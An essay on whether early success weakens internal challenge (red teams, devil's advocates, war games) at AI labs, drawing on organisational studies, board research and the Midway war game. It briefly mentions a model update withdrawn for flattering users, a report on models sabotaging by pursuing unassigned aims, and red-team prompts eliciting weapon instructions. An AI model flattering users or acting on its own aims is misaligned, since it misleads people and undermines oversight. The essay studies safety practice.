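# Internal dissent and war-gaming at AI labs after early success

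## Internal challenge, early success and how a decline could be shown

Internal challenge is any arrangement or habit by which people inside an organisation contest its plans and claims before it acts on them. It may be a permanent office with a budget, a yearly crisis rehearsal, or a colleague who speaks up in a meeting. Armed forces, intelligence services, banks and space agencies have tried versions of it, and so have the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. At these companies, misjudging the safety of a powerful model could hurt people far outside the company.

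A common worry is that such arrangements weaken after good results. Managers whose decision has just succeeded see less reason to fund critics, and critics who predicted trouble that never came lose their standing. The Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the US Department of Defense, raised this worry in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), published a few months after the invasion of Iraq. The panel wanted more organised criticism partly because it tempers the complacency that often follows success, but it treated that complacency as common knowledge and gave no measurements. The supposed pattern is usually called success-induced rigidity, meaning that after a run of good results people tend to keep to past strategies and consult critics less. The rival idea of threat rigidity attributes rigidity to danger instead.

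### Dissenters, devil's advocates, red teams and war games

Suppose the owner of a busy restaurant wants to open a second one across town.

- Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the dissenting view. The head cook thinks the new street is too quiet and tells the owner so.
- A devil's advocate is a person or unit with the task of arguing against the prevailing view, whatever they believe. The owner asks the accountant, who likes the plan, to make the best case against it.
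- A red team is a group that attacks a plan or system, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. Two friends spend an evening trying to leave the first restaurant without paying.
- A war game is a rehearsal of a conflict or crisis in which people play the sides and their decisions change the outcome. The owner plays through the first six months on a kitchen table while a cousin, as the pizzeria opposite, answers each move with one of her own.

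The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that the cook and the accountant would have the same effect, even if they used exactly the same words. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment on this point, which kept the arguments the same and varied only whether participants thought the person believed them or had been assigned to make them.

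People use "red team" loosely. The Defense Science Board applied the term to surrogate enemies, devil's advocates and advisory boards. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves "red cell" for people who adopt an adversary's viewpoint, and uses "red team" for any group that rigorously analyses and challenges plans and assumptions. At AI labs, the term most often means people who try to make a model misbehave, which is a narrower job than challenging the company's plans.

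"War game" has a more precise definition. Peter Perla's 1990 definition, quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, excludes the movement of actual forces and requires that the players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. NATO also puts decision-making by players first among the elements of a war game, ahead of friction and feedback. A slide show about a possible crisis therefore doesn't count. A tabletop exercise, in which staff sit in a room and decide step by step how they would respond to an unfolding emergency, is a simple war game.

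### What AI labs have instead

Most large labs publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards that different model capabilities require. These dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, a model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological risk if it can meaningfully help a novice with only basic technical training develop a known threat. It reaches the third if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better tools may bring out more later. Such a test counts as internal challenge only if a bad result can delay a release. OpenAI commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards reduce that risk.

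The closest thing to a red team for plans is a group that attacks the lab's own safety argument, its written case that a model's risk is acceptable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to catastrophe by acting on aims nobody had given them. Two other researchers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the argument internally, METR reviewed it externally, and Anthropic released both reviews with the report.

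Incident drills are the AI labs' equivalent of war games, but there is little public information about them. OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, made one team responsible for managing safety drills. The May 2026 framework describes a plan for detecting, triaging and investigating incidents but does not mention rehearsing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies whether they had run a full live emergency drill in the past year. The Chinese lab Z.ai said it had, while OpenAI and Anthropic chose "Other". OpenAI cited a real emergency, in which it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, and Anthropic cited its policy documents. Z.ai's answer is weak evidence that it is well prepared, since it has no published safety framework and the Institute's reviewers gave it a D minus overall.

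A safety advisory group is a committee of senior staff that reviews test results and advises on release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Members are supposed to say what they think, unlike strict devil's advocates, who must argue against a proposal whether or not they agree with it. Devil's advocates of this kind are hard to find in the labs' published policies.

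Outside evaluators test a lab's models or review its risk claims. METR, the best known of them, ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, describes a more modest purpose in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, where third parties confirm a lab's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise, "where appropriate". Outside evaluators don't fit the definition of internal challenge, but they are relevant because a lab decides how much access to give them, and that decision reveals something about how willing it is to hear criticism.

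### A claim with three links

"Success made them stop listening" sounds like one claim. It contains three, and each can be false while the others are true.

1. Success came first. If a lab dissolved its review team before its product took off, success cannot be the cause.
2. Challenge then declined. The comparison is with the same organisation at an earlier date, because a company that never had critics has lost none.
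3. The decline made decisions worse. Critics can be wrong, or right and useless. The chairman of the Defense Science Board called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best", so nobody can assume that losing one does damage.

A case that satisfies the first two links shows only an order of events, so someone must still rule out other causes of the decline. Judging the third link fairly means asking whether the decision-makers missed or dismissed something that a working critic would have raised at the time, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether a gamble was reasonable.

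For an AI lab, early success means rapid growth in users or revenue, or a technical lead over rivals, before its safety judgement has faced a serious test. A lab may have the best model but few customers, or a huge user base for a product that competitors have already overtaken, so each case study has to state which measure of success it uses and give a date for it.

A run of good results carries very little information about rare disasters. If each release from a hypothetical lab has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of ten releases in a row without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the true risk were ten times smaller, 0.2%, the figure would be about 98%. Ten clean releases therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Managers who treat those releases as proof that the critics exaggerated are making an arithmetic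 error, and success-induced rigidity, if it exists, may consist largely of that error.

Internal challenge has two parts, capacity and use. Capacity is the people, money, access and formal rights available for challenge. Use is whether anyone consults the critics and whether an objection ever changes a plan. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they scored the published policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee but 50% for that committee's power to push back, since company leaders can also decide without its participation. That 50% was still a joint top score, and seven of the twelve companies got 10% or less. Outsiders tend to count teams and job titles because capacity is easier to document. But a lab could keep every title and stop consulting the critics, or it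 could abolish a team whose former members still block bad releases from other roles.

### Seven indicators

Outsiders can check the claim that "they stopped listening" by asking the questions below about a lab before and after a success. Most of the questions are based on the Defense Science Board's account of why red teams fail. The board's best example of a red team that lasted was a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that searches for ways an enemy could find and destroy American missile submarines.

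1. Who appoints the challenger? The chair of OpenAI's advisory group serves a one-year term, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete, to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A short term may keep a chair from going native. It may also leave the chair dependent on whoever hands out the next job.
2. Whom does the challenger report to? The Navy programme answers to a senior official outside the submarine programme's own chain of command, with the power to order corrections. Britain's defence ministry has an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge that advises the defence secretary directly, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).
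3. What may it see? The Navy's critics get the details of the system they attack. Most outside evaluators of AI get the same access as any paying customer, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found in a survey of practice up to December 2025.
4. How long does it have? Critics who arrive after a company has spent the money can only annoy people. Brundage and colleagues also describe pressure inside labs on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch date holds.
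5. Can it delay a decision? The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. It urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the advisory group.
6. May it publish? None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without suppression. For internal critics the matter is less simple, because the Defense Science Board found that a red team which leaks its conclusions loses the confidence of the people it advises.
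7. What happens to people who object? Promotion, transfer, dismissal and legal threats are all visible to colleagues, who draw their own conclusions about whether to speak next time.

A low score on these indicators at a single date shows that challenge is weak, but showing decline requires a fall between two dates. A rejected objection does not count as decline, because people can take critics seriously without agreeing with them. The board warned that a red team too far from the decisions becomes "just another sideline critic", and it saw balancing independence against closeness to decisions as a large part of the job. Written policy is a weak guide to conduct, as Stelling and colleagues concede about their own scores, so testimony and dated decisions, where they exist, deserve more weight than organisation charts.

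### Why studying only failures misleads

The obvious way to test the claim is to collect famous disasters and look for silenced critics. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Of 100 successful organisations, 80 cut back internal challenge and 20 kept it, with these results:

| | Later failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut challenge | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Kept challenge | 4 | 16 | 20 |

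In this invented example, cutting challenge makes no difference, because the failure rate is 20% in both rows. But a researcher who studies only the 20 failures would find that 16 of them, or 80%, had cut challenge first, which looks like strong evidence against cutting it. If the bottom row were different, and only 2 of the 20 organisations that kept their critics had failed, cutting challenge would double the risk, from 10% to 20%. The researcher would then find that 16 of the 18 failures, or 89%, had cut challenge first. It is almost impossible to tell from failures alone whether critics are useless or halve the risk.

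A second gap in the table is that it includes only successful organisations. If 80 out of 100 struggling organisations also cut internal challenge, success does not explain which organisations keep their critics, whatever happens afterwards. Testing the second link of the claim requires a comparison with struggling organisations, and testing the third requires including organisations that did not fail.

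Real evidence leans towards failures because inquiries open the files of organisations that have had a disaster. Brundage and colleagues note that many industries accepted rigorous outside scrutiny only after serious incidents. American law, for example, required approval of new drugs before sale only after a toxic medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Most large organisations probably have records of ignored warnings, but nobody reviews them when things turn out well. Cases that did not end in failure therefore carry unusual weight. One is the Navy's submarine programme, which kept its independence through three decades, including the end of the Cold War, about as complete a success as a military organisation can have.

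### What else could cause a decline

Four other explanations compete with success, and at a fast-growing AI lab all four tend to arrive in the same year.

Growth is the most ordinary explanation for a decline in internal challenge. When a company triples its staff but keeps its safety team the same size, the team becomes a smaller share of the company, and people who once objected over lunch no longer know whom to tell. This happens without anyone choosing to listen less. If growth is the cause, critics will have kept their numbers, access and rights, but the company will be making more decisions than they can keep up with.

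Competition leaves labs less time for review and more to lose from delay. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold, some citing competitors' actions. Labs that are behind should cut internal challenge at least as much as leading labs if competition is the cause, but less if the cause is rigidity brought on by success.

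If cost-cutting explains a decline in internal challenge, other departments should face cuts too. But the effects of cost-cutting and early success can be hard to separate, as when OpenAI broke up a risk-assessment team in August 2026. At the time, its annual revenue was running above $40 billion and it was trimming projects ahead of a stock-market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

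Companies also move safety work into product teams, and often say this strengthens it. They may be right, because engineers who sit beside the people building a product learn of problems sooner and can fix them without a dispute. But those engineers also answer to a manager who has a launch date to meet and influences their bonuses, which can weaken safety work. Headcount is no guide to which effect is stronger. It is much more useful to know whom the engineers report to and whether they can delay a launch. Organizations can also make such a move for reasons unrelated to success. In the 2021 edition of its handbook, the UK Ministry of Defence shifted attention from separate red teams to a "red team mindset" for everyone, citing scarce resources and the pace of events.

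## Experiments and company data on success, critics and devil's advocates

Researchers can test indirectly whether success makes managers stop listening to their critics sooner, either by comparing many companies that faced the same shock or by assigning success at random in a laboratory. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) used both methods in *The Paradox of Success*.

### Airlines and trucking firms after deregulation

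For decades the US government decided which airlines could enter the business and what they could charge, and it regulated trucking similarly. It deregulated airlines in October 1978 and trucking in 1980. Audia and colleagues followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms from five years before deregulation to five years after, to see whether the companies that had done best under the old rules were the slowest to adapt to the new ones.

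They measured success as return on sales (profit per dollar of revenue) compared with the industry's median, averaged over the five years before deregulation. They measured persistence by how little seven ratios changed in the five years after it. The ratios included marketing expenses per mile for airlines and average haul length for trucking firms. The results below are standardised coefficients, so the first figure means that an airline one standard deviation more profitable than average before deregulation was 0.83 standard deviations more persistent after it. The analysis controls for a company's size, the diversity of its markets and any change of chief executive.

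| | 25 airlines | 125 trucking firms |
|---|---|---|
| Past profitability → later persistence | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Persistence → change in profitability | −0.82 | −0.13 |

Success predicted persistence in both industries, with past profitability accounting for an extra 42% of the variation in persistence among airlines and 5% among truckers. The link from persistence to falling profits was clear for airlines but borderline for truckers, missing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Larger companies also persisted more in both industries, which fits the idea that growth alone makes organisations rigid.

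There is reason to doubt the second row of the table, because the change in profitability is the later figure minus the earlier one. A company with unusually good years before deregulation would probably have become less profitable whatever it did. Audia and colleagues did not hold past profitability constant when they estimated the harm from persistence, but their published correlations allow a rough correction. It shrinks the correlation between persistence and change in profitability from −0.12 to about −0.01 among truckers, and from −0.39 to about −0.21 among airlines. The corrected airline figure is not distinguishable from zero in a sample of 25. The company data therefore support the claim that success leads to persistence much better than the claim that persistence does damage.

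The measure of persistence would also give an airline that overhauled everything in the first months of 1979 and then held steady the same high score as one that never changed. The samples include only companies that lasted long enough to leave nearly complete records, so they leave out firms that deregulation quickly put out of business, whether stubborn or reckless.

Other research also links success to persistence. Audia and colleagues cite earlier studies, including ones of 450 California hospitals and 67 semiconductor producers, in which high performers changed strategy less. AI is plainly an industry where technology changes continuously and without warning, and they say it is unclear whether their findings apply to such industries.

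### A phone company with critics for hire

The company records contain only ratios, so they don't show whether successful managers stopped listening to other people. To study that, Audia and colleagues built a computer game. Each of 168 final-year university students ran an imaginary mobile phone company, Douglas Cellular, for 13 simulated years, starting with 7% of the regional market and aiming for 25%. The researchers randomly assigned players to low, moderate or high success. All players received some advice about which strategies would work, but the moderate- and high-success groups received much more detailed advice. The advice had the intended effect. In year nine, players in the high-success group rated their results at 6.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.6 in the low-success group.

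For the first eight years, buying network capacity, hiring salespeople and advertising heavily were profitable. Then the government opened the regional markets to outside competitors, growth slowed, and the same spending brought in fewer customers and cut profits. Price cuts, which had been useless, became one of the best moves.

From the second year, players could pay $25,000 an item for information. They could buy reports on the industry or on customers, the opinions of executives who had supported their character, Mr Douglas, in the past, or the opinions of executives who had questioned his judgement. These purchases measure almost directly whether success makes people consult critics less.

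More successful players made slightly fewer requests to critics. The correlation was −0.18, so success accounted for about 3% of the variation in those requests. Total information-seeking was almost unrelated to success (0.04). Successful players did not replace critics with supporters, since their requests to past supporters also fell a little, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. Players in general did not avoid critics either. Over the last five years of the game, the average player consulted critics 1.26 times and supporters 1.02 times.

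Successful players persisted more with heavy advertising and hiring (a standardised coefficient of 0.40), but it is hard to say how much of that came from neglecting critics. The simple correlation between consulting critics and persisting was only −0.11, again too small to distinguish from zero. The relationship was much stronger (−0.40) in a regression that also included requests to supporters. Among players who consulted supporters equally often, those who consulted critics more were more likely to change course. The two kinds of request were closely correlated (0.79) because some players bought a lot of advice. Audia and colleagues add that critics still mattered when they tested one explanation at a time. But players bought the advice during the same years in which they persisted or changed, so a player who had already decided to change might have consulted critics afterwards.

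Ambition explains better than laziness why successful players persisted with something that had stopped working. They were trying harder, aiming for a much larger market share the following year (0.71), and players with higher targets persisted more (0.50).

Persistence with the old strategy was associated with a steep fall in profits (−0.74), but the researchers had designed the game so that this strategy would fail after year eight, and the figure mostly confirms that it did. Players in the high-success group may also have stuck to the plan because they trusted its source, which had seemed reliable and had given them detailed instructions that worked. A company that found its own way to success would have no such source to trust.

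Each participant played the game alone. Audia and colleagues suggest that success may also limit dissent inside top management teams and strengthen the dominant group until it can suppress demands for change before anyone voices them, but they didn't measure either effect. Their players also got a new market-share figure every year, whereas an organisation guarding against rare accidents, as NASA was, may see only good results until an accident happens.

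According to the paper, managers should seek out critics but need not follow them, because great business leaders have typically succeeded by ignoring critics. Managers can also change how they measure success. Boeing already had the largest share of the aerospace market when its executives started tracking how much of the airlines' fleets consisted of new aircraft, a figure that made the company look much less dominant.

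### Flattered chief executives

Some of a chief executive's colleagues have reasons to be agreeable. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set Up for a Fall*, surveyed 451 heads of large American companies and 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with them. The average colleague reported slightly exaggerating a compliment about the chief executive's strategic insight 3.6 times in the past year, and expressing agreement they didn't fully feel 3.3 times. One director recalled telling a chief executive whose strategy had drawn criticism, "Hey, don't worry about the critics".

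Flattery led to rigidity. Chief executives who received more of it rated their own judgement further above their colleagues' ratings of it (a correlation of 0.24). Overconfident chief executives changed strategy less when their companies were doing badly, and the companies that didn't change tended to keep doing badly.

The flattery went to people with high social status, which Park and colleagues measured by seats on other boards, elite schooling and membership of exclusive clubs. Once the analysis allowed for status, a company's financial performance had no statistically significant effect on how much flattery its chief executive received. A long run of success may well bring board seats and invitations to clubs, so success could still increase flattery slowly and indirectly.

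The researchers also found that colleagues passed on negative information about performance, competitors and the execution of strategy just as often to heavily flattered chief executives as to others. The problem seems to have come after the news arrived, when overconfident people could blame the economy or their subordinates. Counting the warnings delivered would not have revealed it. At AI labs, risk reports could likewise reach the chief executive on schedule without changing anything.

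Most of the flattery came from managers and directors at other companies, and subordinates were a small part of the sample for most chief executives. That limits what the study can show about dissent inside a firm. Encouragingly, chief executives in the survey who sought advice from people outside their circle of friends, or with a different professional background, changed strategy more.

### Boards that relax after good results

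Directors are supposed to challenge a chief executive whatever the results. Tuggle and Sirmon (2010), in *Commanding board of director attention*, analysed hundreds of board meeting transcripts and found that directors gave less attention to monitoring management when their company was doing better than it had before, and more when it was doing worse.

This is better evidence for the second link of the claim than the phone company game, because it covers real boards, records what they discussed, and measures success against each company's own past. It isn't evidence of harm, since directors have little time and may reasonably spend it where something is going wrong. However, good results are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

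Directors also monitored less when the chief executive chaired the board, partly because that gave the chief executive control of the agenda and meeting location. Tuggle and Sirmon found that this arrangement and recent performance each changed the other's effect on monitoring. So any explanation of why a board stopped asking questions has to include the board's independence.

### The RAND Corporation

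RAND, a research institute, began by studying weapons planning for the US Air Force. From the late 1940s it produced about a decade of groundbreaking work in systems analysis and game theory, but then its flow of new ideas slowed. James March, Mie Augier and Andrew Marshall studied this decline and blamed both the self-confidence and the growth that success brought, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Lee, 2015). March argues that confident people repeat what worked and pay little attention to contrary evidence.

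Between 1948 and 1962, RAND grew from 225 employees to 1,100, and its annual budget rose from $3.5 million to more than $20 million. Researchers who had once mixed freely across disciplines began to stay with people they already knew, and the number of committees grew. RAND had hired many of its early staff by asking its own researchers to recommend the cleverest people they knew. Later it hired more people who cared about pay and promotion, and the most independent thinkers left.

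RAND succeeded, grew and became confident in the same years, so its history cannot separate the effects of growth from those of overconfidence. March and his colleagues were also explaining a decline in originality, not in internal challenge. Their account is useful mainly because it describes how an organisation can lose its authentic dissenters without closing an office or silencing anyone. As it grows, the people who like to argue leave for workplaces that suit them better.

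### Danger, spare money and fear of wasted effort

In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton drew on earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations to argue that people under threat take in less information, fall back on familiar responses and centralise decisions. They called this pattern threat rigidity. If they are right, critics are safest when an organisation is doing well, and people stop listening to them when it is in danger.

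Some of the evidence above goes against this. The least successful players in the phone company game were the most ready to change, and companies in the survey by Park and colleagues changed strategy more, on average, when they were doing badly. Neither result is decisive, because failing in the game could not ruin the players, and a mediocre year may disappoint a large corporation's managers without frightening them. The finding that some boards monitored more closely after bad results is mixed evidence. Those boards paid more attention, which goes against threat rigidity, but closer supervision from the top is a form of central control, which the theory predicts.

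Both theories could be right. Staw's later research on failing projects, as Audia and colleagues summarise it, found that people who had chosen a losing course often stuck to it because they didn't want to admit failure. Successful people persist because they expect conditions to stay the same, and failing people because they expect conditions to improve. If rigidity is common at both extremes, organisations with middling results may listen best, and a direct comparison of successful and failing organisations could show no difference.

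A company with a hit product and a fast-moving rival is both successful and threatened, so either condition could explain a loss of critics there. A company that is comfortably ahead and feels safe is more informative, because only success-induced rigidity predicts that it would lose critics. A company that is close to ruin and has never done well is also more informative.

There is also an argument that success should produce more internal challenge. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March pointed out that prosperous organisations build up spare resources, or slack, which can support projects they would refuse to fund in hard times. A review team with no product to sell is one such project. The evidence here suggests that money increases an organisation's capacity for internal challenge more readily than its use of that capacity. RAND's budget grew almost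 sixfold while its originality faded, and the successful players in the phone company game, who presumably had more to spend, bought no more information than the others.

Some rigidity after success doesn't come from a failure to listen. In *How to escape the success trap* (2021), Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, argues that a successful company can find change difficult even if its managers are completely rational and watch every new technology. Employees know that the old business is profitable, so they expect management to return to it if the new project brings no quick results. They therefore hold back effort that would probably be wasted, and the project fails.

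Ide's example is Ugur Sahin, a founder of the vaccine maker BioNTech, who recalled that drug companies used to abandon collaborations with his group after two or three years because they had changed direction. Sahin found this frustrating enough to start his own firm. If Ide is right, a company's persistence is poor evidence that its managers ignored criticism. They may have agreed with it but failed to persuade their staff that the change would last.

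### What an assigned critic adds

If success weakens internal challenge, the harm depends on what the critics were contributing. Most experiments on critics' contributions concern devil's advocates, who are easier to study than authentic dissenters because a researcher can appoint them.

The early results on devil's advocates were favourable. Charles Schwenk pooled them statistically in a 1990 meta-analysis and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), concluded that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who had none. Valacich and Schwenk, summarising two decades of work in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups performed better with devil's advocacy than with uncontested expert advice. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative plan.

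Having to propose an alternative may even be a distraction. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and had each use one method or the other. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer. An organisation in a hurry would notice the delay immediately, but might never learn that the assumptions had improved.

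This evidence suggests that abolishing a devil's advocate without a replacement would make decisions somewhat worse, though another available critic might have been more useful than the devil's advocate.

### Assigned critics and authentic dissenters

Charlan Nemeth began testing that question with three graduate students at Berkeley in 1998, work she describes in Spirituality & Health. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. Nemeth had picked a case in which everybody would favour a low award, and every participant favoured one below $150,000.

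Participants received scripted messages that they believed came from the other three members of their group. Two of the members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too or argued for high compensation, which was presented either as a sincere opinion or as a response to the experimenter's request for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case.

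Participants who had faced an authentic dissenter considered both sides and produced more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defence of their original view. Nemeth concludes that the technique backfires by helping people convince themselves they were right all along. Her conclusion goes a little beyond the comparison she describes, which is between a devil's advocate and an authentic dissenter. A devil's advocate may do less good than an authentic dissenter but still be better than no critic, as Schwenk's meta-analysis would suggest.

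*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment that addressed the objection that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer, while an accomplice of the experimenter typed the dissenting comments from a fixed script. The experiment compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who kept her own opinion to herself, one who openly agreed with the majority but argued against it, and one who openly believed what she argued.

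The third devil's advocate differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Participants proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only after facing the authentic dissenter. Results for the three devil's advocates did not differ on any measure.

Nemeth's explanation is that people find it hard to argue with someone who is pretending, and that an assigned critic shows none of the courage that makes others doubt their own views. If she is right, an organisation can weaken a sincere critic by making the criticism official, because colleagues can then easily dismiss a good argument by saying the critic is only doing her job.

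The experiments come from one research group and used short exchanges of typed messages among strangers. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied a more realistic population in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), putting 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups everyone initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured confirmation bias, meaning how far each group sought out information that supported its preferred option.

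In a review of their research, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that a devil's advocate reduced the bias, but less than genuine differences of preference did. Nemeth judged devil's advocates more harshly. An experiment with a scripted critic can isolate the effect of sincerity because the critic's words stay the same. In a group with real disagreement, the dissenter may also know different things, ask different questions and refuse to give in, so the benefit can't be credited to sincerity alone.

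This research also gives some support to the idea that success makes people less willing to listen to criticism, although nobody in these experiments had a history of success. *Productive conflict in group decision making* gives confidence an important part in its explanation, and Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that like-minded groups became more biased as they grew more confident and more committed to their choice. In the phone company game, success made players more confident in their strategy (a correlation of 0.31). Together, the findings suggest that good results could lead to a one-sided search for evidence by raising confidence, but no experiment tests the whole sequence.

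Authentic dissent has drawbacks too. De Dreu and Weingart cite evidence that groups decide better when their members disagree beforehand, but that this advantage breaks down quickly once the conflict becomes intense. Nemeth acknowledges that dissent breeds dislike, which is why managers keep looking for a polite substitute. Authentic dissent is also an unreliable safeguard, because an organisation can easily appoint a devil's advocate but cannot order somebody to disagree sincerely. It can only hire people with different views and avoid punishing them. Some people seem readier than others to take the opposing side without being assigned to. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item questionnaire to measure that tendency, developed using four studies with 1,481 participants in all.

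These results apply only partly to red teams. Nemeth doubts that competing teams can replace sincere disagreement, since they too are playing a role. But her experiments tested arguments, which listeners can discount by questioning the speaker's motives. A red team at an AI lab often produces a demonstration, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. Whether the prompt works doesn't depend on what the tester believes. Sincerity should matter more in disputes that no test can settle, such as whether to delay a release because of a risk that has not yet appeared.

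The experiments also lasted about an hour, and none examined a permanent office like the devil's advocate unit in Israeli military intelligence. Over several years, such an office might earn respect by being right, or colleagues might learn to ignore it.

The Catholic Church is a rare example of an institution that weakened a long-established devil's advocate. From 1587, an official argued against each proposed saint, for instance by offering natural explanations for supposed miracles. Pope John Paul II reduced the adversarial part of the job in 1983. Callard points out in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate* that the Church canonised more people during his pontificate than in the previous four hundred years of the process. The earlier scrutiny may have been keeping out weak candidates. The pope may also have already decided that he wanted more saints, and reduced the devil's advocate's influence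 as part of streamlining the whole procedure.

The Church still invited some criticism. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to make the case against her. He believed what he argued, and the Church heard him out before deciding that his argument was irrelevant.

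## Two overruled war games: Midway in 1942 and Millennium Challenge in 2002

Unlike a devil's advocate, who can only argue, a player in a war game can win, and senior officers then have to decide what to do about it. In two well-known games, they changed the result. The Japanese navy did so in May 1942 while rehearsing its attack on Midway, where it lost four aircraft carriers a month later. The US military did so in 2002 after a retired Marine general sank much of an American fleet in a simulation. The Japanese game is much stronger evidence that successful organizations stop listening, although people often cite both as proof.

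### Japan's five months of victories

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carriers crippled the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, and three days later aircraft from Japan sank two large British warships off Malaya. By the end of April 1942 the Japanese navy had helped to conquer most of Southeast Asia, bombed the Australian port of Darwin and raided the Indian Ocean without losing a carrier. Writers often describe Japan in these months as suffering from "victory disease", the complacency that a run of victories can bring on.

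Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, planned to seize Midway, an atoll about 1,100 miles northwest of Hawaii, to lure out the surviving American carriers and destroy them. The plan used almost 140 warships, though most of the striking power lay in four carriers under Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo. The naval staff in Tokyo objected in early April but gave in when they learned that Yamamoto might resign. The American bombing of Tokyo on 18 April weakened the remaining opposition. The navy had already committed itself to the plan by the time senior officers met aboard the battleship Yamato in early May to rehearse it.

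### The dice at Midway

The best-known account of the rehearsal is in *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*. Its authors were Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, and Masatake Okumiya, a staff officer who served as an umpire in the game. They describe these steps:

1. Nagumo's aircraft are away attacking Midway when American land-based bombers attack his carriers.
2. Okumiya rolls dice, as the rules require, and scores nine hits. Two carriers, Akagi and Kaga, sink.
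3. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, Yamamoto's chief of staff, is presiding over the game. He cuts the nine hits to three, so Kaga still sinks but Akagi escapes with slight damage.
4. The game moves on to later operations against New Caledonia and Fiji, and Kaga is back in play.

During the same games, someone asked what Nagumo would do if American carriers appeared on his flank while he was attacking Midway. His staff officer answered so vaguely that there seemed to be no plan. Ugaki, who had changed the score, told Nagumo's staff to give the possibility more thought. A month later, American carriers were waiting northeast of Midway, and their dive-bombers wrecked three of the four Japanese carriers within minutes.

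*Battle of Midway*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a harsher version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Chester Nimitz later did, an umpire ruled it "impossible", and the Japanese got their lost ships back. In Fuchida and Okumiya's version, the ambush came up only as a question, and land-based bombers sank the carriers. The two versions may describe different moments in several days of play, or later writers may have merged them. Reducing a dice roll changes only the score, whereas forbidding the ambush keeps the players from exploring the possibility that most needed exploring.

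Fuchida is a poor witness. For two generations American historians relied on his book, along with Nagumo's report and post-war interrogations, according to a HistoryNet review of Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's *Shattered Sword* (2005). *Shattered Sword* rejects, among other things, Fuchida's claim that the Japanese carriers were minutes away from launching a strike when the dive-bombers arrived. Another HistoryNet review says the book proves that he often lied. These criticisms concern the battle, not the rehearsal, and the dice story presumably came from Okumiya, who rolled the dice. But Okumiya may have enjoyed remembering himself as the umpire who got it right, and Ugaki died hours after Japan announced its surrender, before he could give his side.

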